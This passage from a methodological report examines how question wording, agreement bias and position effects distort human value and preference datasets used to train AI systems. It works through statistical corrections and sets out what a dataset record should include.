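The project's finding that opinion was not very polarised is more secure. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as 1 minus the difference between the shares agreeing and disagreeing, so 1 means an even split. The median was 0.25. For a statement that most people accept, agreement bias lowers this index by a proportion *a*. Even if *a* were 20%, the true median would be only about 0.31.

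The opening statements could have introduced leading wording. Huang and colleagues think these statements made little difference, because only the first few voters would have been more likely to see them. However, in pilot runs without opening statements, participants often proposed out-of-scope rules, which suggests that the statements affected what people wrote. Early participants may have imitated the opening statements, and later participants may have imitated the early ones.

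After the vote, the researchers also merged similar statements and rewrote the results as instructions for comparing two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", but someone could agree with the first and still prefer a blunt, useful answer to the most respectful one. Three statements became "The AI should be kind, honest, objective and helpful", and nobody voted on that combination. Three researchers did the merging independently and then settled their differences, which guards against one person's quirks but doesn't remove an assumption that all three share.

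The public list includes a statement similar to this report's running example. "The AI must respect human autonomy" passed the vote and became "Choose the response that most respects human autonomy". A developer can't tell from the votes which meaning of "autonomy" people had in mind.

A researcher could use the published votes to look for agreement bias. One opening statement put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, while another put individual liberty and personal responsibility ahead of collective welfare. Few people could sincerely agree with both, so if many voters did, that would suggest they were agreeing out of habit. Finding only a few would be weaker evidence against the bias, because people may think harder about a contested subject than about whether an AI should be friendly. Neither statement reached the final list because the two opinion groups disagreed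 about them.

### An experiment that changed only the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether the question people answer while labelling preferences affects what a system learns. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, so this too is evidence about human-written wording.

Participants learned a simple driving game in which a vehicle loses points for moving and gains them for collecting coins or reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so the researchers could check the labels against a known standard, which is impossible in most studies of values.

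A program that learns from such labels has to assume how people choose between paths. It might assume that they prefer the path that collects more points, or the one whose decisions are closer to the best possible play. The two can conflict, because a poor decision, such as buying a lottery ticket, can still have a good outcome.

The researchers randomly assigned nine people to each of three questions:

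| Question | What it was for | Change in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | Comparison | – |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | To make people judge by points | Small shift in the intended direction, significant at the 5% level |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | To make people judge by decisions | Smaller shift in the intended direction, not significant |

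The researchers then used samples of the labels to train reward functions, formulas that score the vehicle's moves. When the program's assumption matched the altered question, the learned function led to near-optimal play more often than one learned from answers to the plain question.

In a follow-up with ten people per question, the game had tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. A new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider both the points collected and where the vehicle ended up. It did not significantly shift labels towards that standard. Its main effect was a significant shift towards judging by decisions, which the researchers had not predicted despite choosing the wording carefully.

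The evidence is limited. With nine or ten people per question, one unusual person can affect the result. The significance test treated labels from the same person as independent, which they are not, so it probably overstates the certainty. The comparison of reward functions relied on reading graphs, without a formal test. People were also judging paths in a game whose scoring they had just learned, not a chatbot's moral advice.

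The altered questions called for a different judgement and were not just slanted versions of the original. The learned function improved when the program used the matching assumption. If a value dataset contained only the chosen paths, a developer could not tell from it which judgement people had made, and could easily train on the labels under the wrong assumption.

### Correcting for agreement

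A balanced set offsets much of the agreement bias in an average. But it can make comparisons between groups worse when a value is popular. Suppose that 80% of each group really support autonomy:

| Measure | Group with *a* at 5% | Group with *a* at 20% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Original statements only | 81% | 84% | +3 points |
| Average of the balanced set | 78.5% | 74% | −4.5 points |

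Someone who agrees with everything scores 50% on a balanced set, which pulls the second group's average further below 80%. The solution is to use the reversed items to estimate *a* for each group and then solve for *p*:

*p* = (agreement with the original − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

In the second group, 84% agree with the original statements and 36% with the reversals. The two add up to 120%, so *a* is 20%, and *p* is 64/80, or 80%.

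Balanced items remove agreement bias completely only if the reversals are fair opposites of the originals and produce as much habitual agreement. *Measuring single constructs by single items* counts the second condition among the "improbable assumptions" required. A balanced set is still worth having, because without one researchers cannot separate habitual agreement from real support.

Correcting an average does not correct the individual answers behind it. In *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021) give an example with ten items, half of them reversed, each scored from 1 to 4. One person's true total is 14 and another's is 36. If each agrees with the five items they should have rejected, their totals become 24 and 26, both close to the midpoint of 25, and the difference between them shrinks from 22 points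 to 2.

A more elaborate repair adds a separate agreement factor to the statistical model:

answer = usual level for the item + effect of the person's value + person's agreement habit + random error

This method relies on reversed items, as did the earlier split between a language model's lean and its habit. It assumes that the habit raises a person's agreement with every item by the same amount. Van Vlimmeren and her colleagues used it in the European analysis, where it greatly improved the statistical model's fit. They also assumed that the habit is unrelated to people's opinions, which is doubtful for some values. A person who values obedience may also be more inclined to defer to a researcher, and the correction would then remove part of the obedience the items were meant to measure.

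A model can fit the data well and still produce inaccurate corrected scores. Nieto and colleagues simulated thousands of datasets in which 40% of people answered some items inconsistently. When the cause was carelessness, the model with the extra factor fitted almost perfectly, however many items were affected. Yet its scores had an average correlation of 0.90 with the scores from error-free answers, compared with 0.93 for a model without the factor. It did no better at recovering individual scores when the cause was habitual agreement. If someone's answers to the originals and the reversals point in opposite directions, the data may not show which half is right. An agreement factor can therefore help researchers see which statements belong together, but developers should not expect it to correct individual training labels.

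A person's tendency to agree also has to be measured on the same questions it is used to correct. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* reports an average correlation of only 0.12 between people's agreement scores on six tests in one sample, and a correlation of 0.50 between two tests in another. So a researcher can't safely take a person's tendency to agree from an old personality test and subtract it from their answers about AI.

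### Correcting for position

When people choose between two options, a researcher can add a position term to the usual model of paired comparisons:

log odds of choosing A = strength of A − strength of B + *c* if A comes first, or − *c* if A comes second

Randomizing whether people see A first or second lets us estimate *c* from the data. If A always comes first, we can't distinguish *c* from a real preference for A.

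The position term assumes that position affects every respondent equally. That assumption fails in the earlier example of randomised order, where a fifth of respondents chose whichever option came first. Respondents chose A 84% of the time when it came first and 64% when it came second, which averages to 74% instead of the real 80%. Adding the position term raises the estimate only to about 75%.

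A model that allows for people who always choose the first option gives the right answer. The difference between 84% and 64% shows that these people make up 20% of the sample, and A's support among the rest is 64/80, or 80%. Both models fit these two percentages perfectly, so the data for one pair can't show which model is right.

A pair with a clear favourite can help show whether position bias nudges everyone slightly or comes from some people choosing by position alone. For example, if 98% of people prefer A and it is listed second, it should win about 97% of choices if everyone gets the same small nudge towards the first option, but only 78% if a fifth of people always choose the first option. A dataset should therefore include a few easy pairs as well as difficult ones.

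### Reweighting and dropping questions

If different people saw different wordings, a researcher can change how much each wording counts. Suppose 800 people saw one version and 200 saw another, with 68% and 56% support. Pooling the answers gives 65.6%, which mostly reflects the version that more people saw. Giving each version equal weight gives 62%, but this estimate is less precise, with the 1,000 answers giving about the same precision as 640 unweighted ones.

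This assumes that the researcher assigned the wordings at random. When a model adapts its questions to each person, as in Anthropic's interviews, the people who saw one wording may already have differed from those who saw another. Equal weighting also only averages over the two wordings, so the result is still biased toward freedom if both wordings praise it.

Dropping faulty questions is simpler, but it can change what the survey covers. Suppose that four of ten cases about autonomy concern medicine and contain leading wording. Support for autonomy averages 80% in those four and 55% in the other six, so dropping the four lowers the overall average from 65% to 55%. Some of that fall may come from removing the slant, but people may also care more about autonomy in medical decisions, and the remaining questions can't be used to separate the two effects.

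Van Vlimmeren and her colleagues faced a version of this problem, because different statements fitted poorly in different parts of Europe. A statement about an adult child's duty to care for a sick parent, for example, was a weak measure of family values in the western countries and a stronger one in the eastern group. Poorly fitting statements are usually deleted, but deleting this one would have suited the western countries at the expense of the eastern ones.

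Researchers should include rules for dropping questions in the plan they register beforehand, and publish the results with and without the dropped questions.

### Why one leading wording can't be repaired

All these repairs depend on variation in how a question was asked, whether a reversed item, a second order or another wording. If everyone saw the same leading question, the data contain no such variation. Suppose 68% of people answered "no" to "Should an AI system meddle when someone stops taking medication?" The dataset would be the same whether the true figure was 68% with no wording effect, 60% with an 8-point effect, or 50% with an 18-point effect.

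The question has only one wording, so reweighting can't correct it, and dropping it would leave no answer. An agreement factor would not help either, because it relies on differences between a person's answers to original and reversed questions. If the word "meddle" pushes everyone in the same direction, it leaves no such difference.

A researcher can estimate the word's effect with a new experiment. Suppose that, in a fresh sample, 70% of the people asked the "meddle" version say no, compared with 63% of those asked the "step in" version. Subtracting the 7-point difference from the original 68% gives 61%. With 2,000 people per version, the difference has a margin of error of about 3 points. The 61% figure assumes that the word has the same effect on the new sample as it had on the original one, perhaps years earlier. It is also only an estimate of how people would have answered the "step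 in" version at the time, and that wording may be slanted too.

Even a perfect estimate of the word's effect would not correct the individual answers. If the word turned 7 people in every 100 from yes to no, the data would not show which people changed. A pollster could still publish a corrected total, but a developer who needs a label from each person would have to ask again.

### The record a dataset should carry

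A later user can apply these repairs only if the dataset includes the information they need. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets because they could find similar prompts rated by the same person. More widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items or varied wordings needed for such checks. This is the minimum record for a value dataset, with the fasting question as an invented example:

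| What to record | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording, options, instructions and order shown to each person | Person 212 saw "decline to help" first, after a question about freedom and harm | Estimating order and position effects |
| Generator and prompt | Model version, date, full prompt and rejected drafts, plus any human edits | Tracing a one-sided set to the model, the prompt or the editor |
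| Review results | Both reviewers' original codes, with the answer each fault favours | Comparing results with and without the flagged questions |
| Experimental effects | "Refuse" instead of "decline" raised support for helping by 7 points, with a margin of error of 3 | Judging whether the effect is large enough to matter |
| Changes made afterwards | Items merged, reworded, dropped or reweighted, with reasons | Rebuilding the results from the original answers |
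| Conclusions that change with wording | Majority support for helping appears with only one of the two wordings | Avoiding a claim that the data can't support |

Researchers should mark untested questions "not tested" in the record, since a later user could mistake a blank for a finding of no effect. They should report a null result with its margin of error for the same reason. They should also record how they assigned wordings, because a table of which wording each person saw doesn't show whether they assigned it at random or based on that person's earlier answers.

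Huang and colleagues set a good example for much of this. They published the anonymised votes and the code that produced their list, and their paper includes the instructions, the opening statements and the table showing how they merged similar statements. A critic can therefore rerun the selection with a different cutoff or look up which original statements a principle came from.

The last row of the table should appear beside the headline result, so that people who never open the data will see it. In the fasting example, a summary might read: "Support for helping was 56% when the alternative was to refuse and 49% when it was to decline." Someone who saw only the 52.5% average would think that a small majority wanted the assistant to help.
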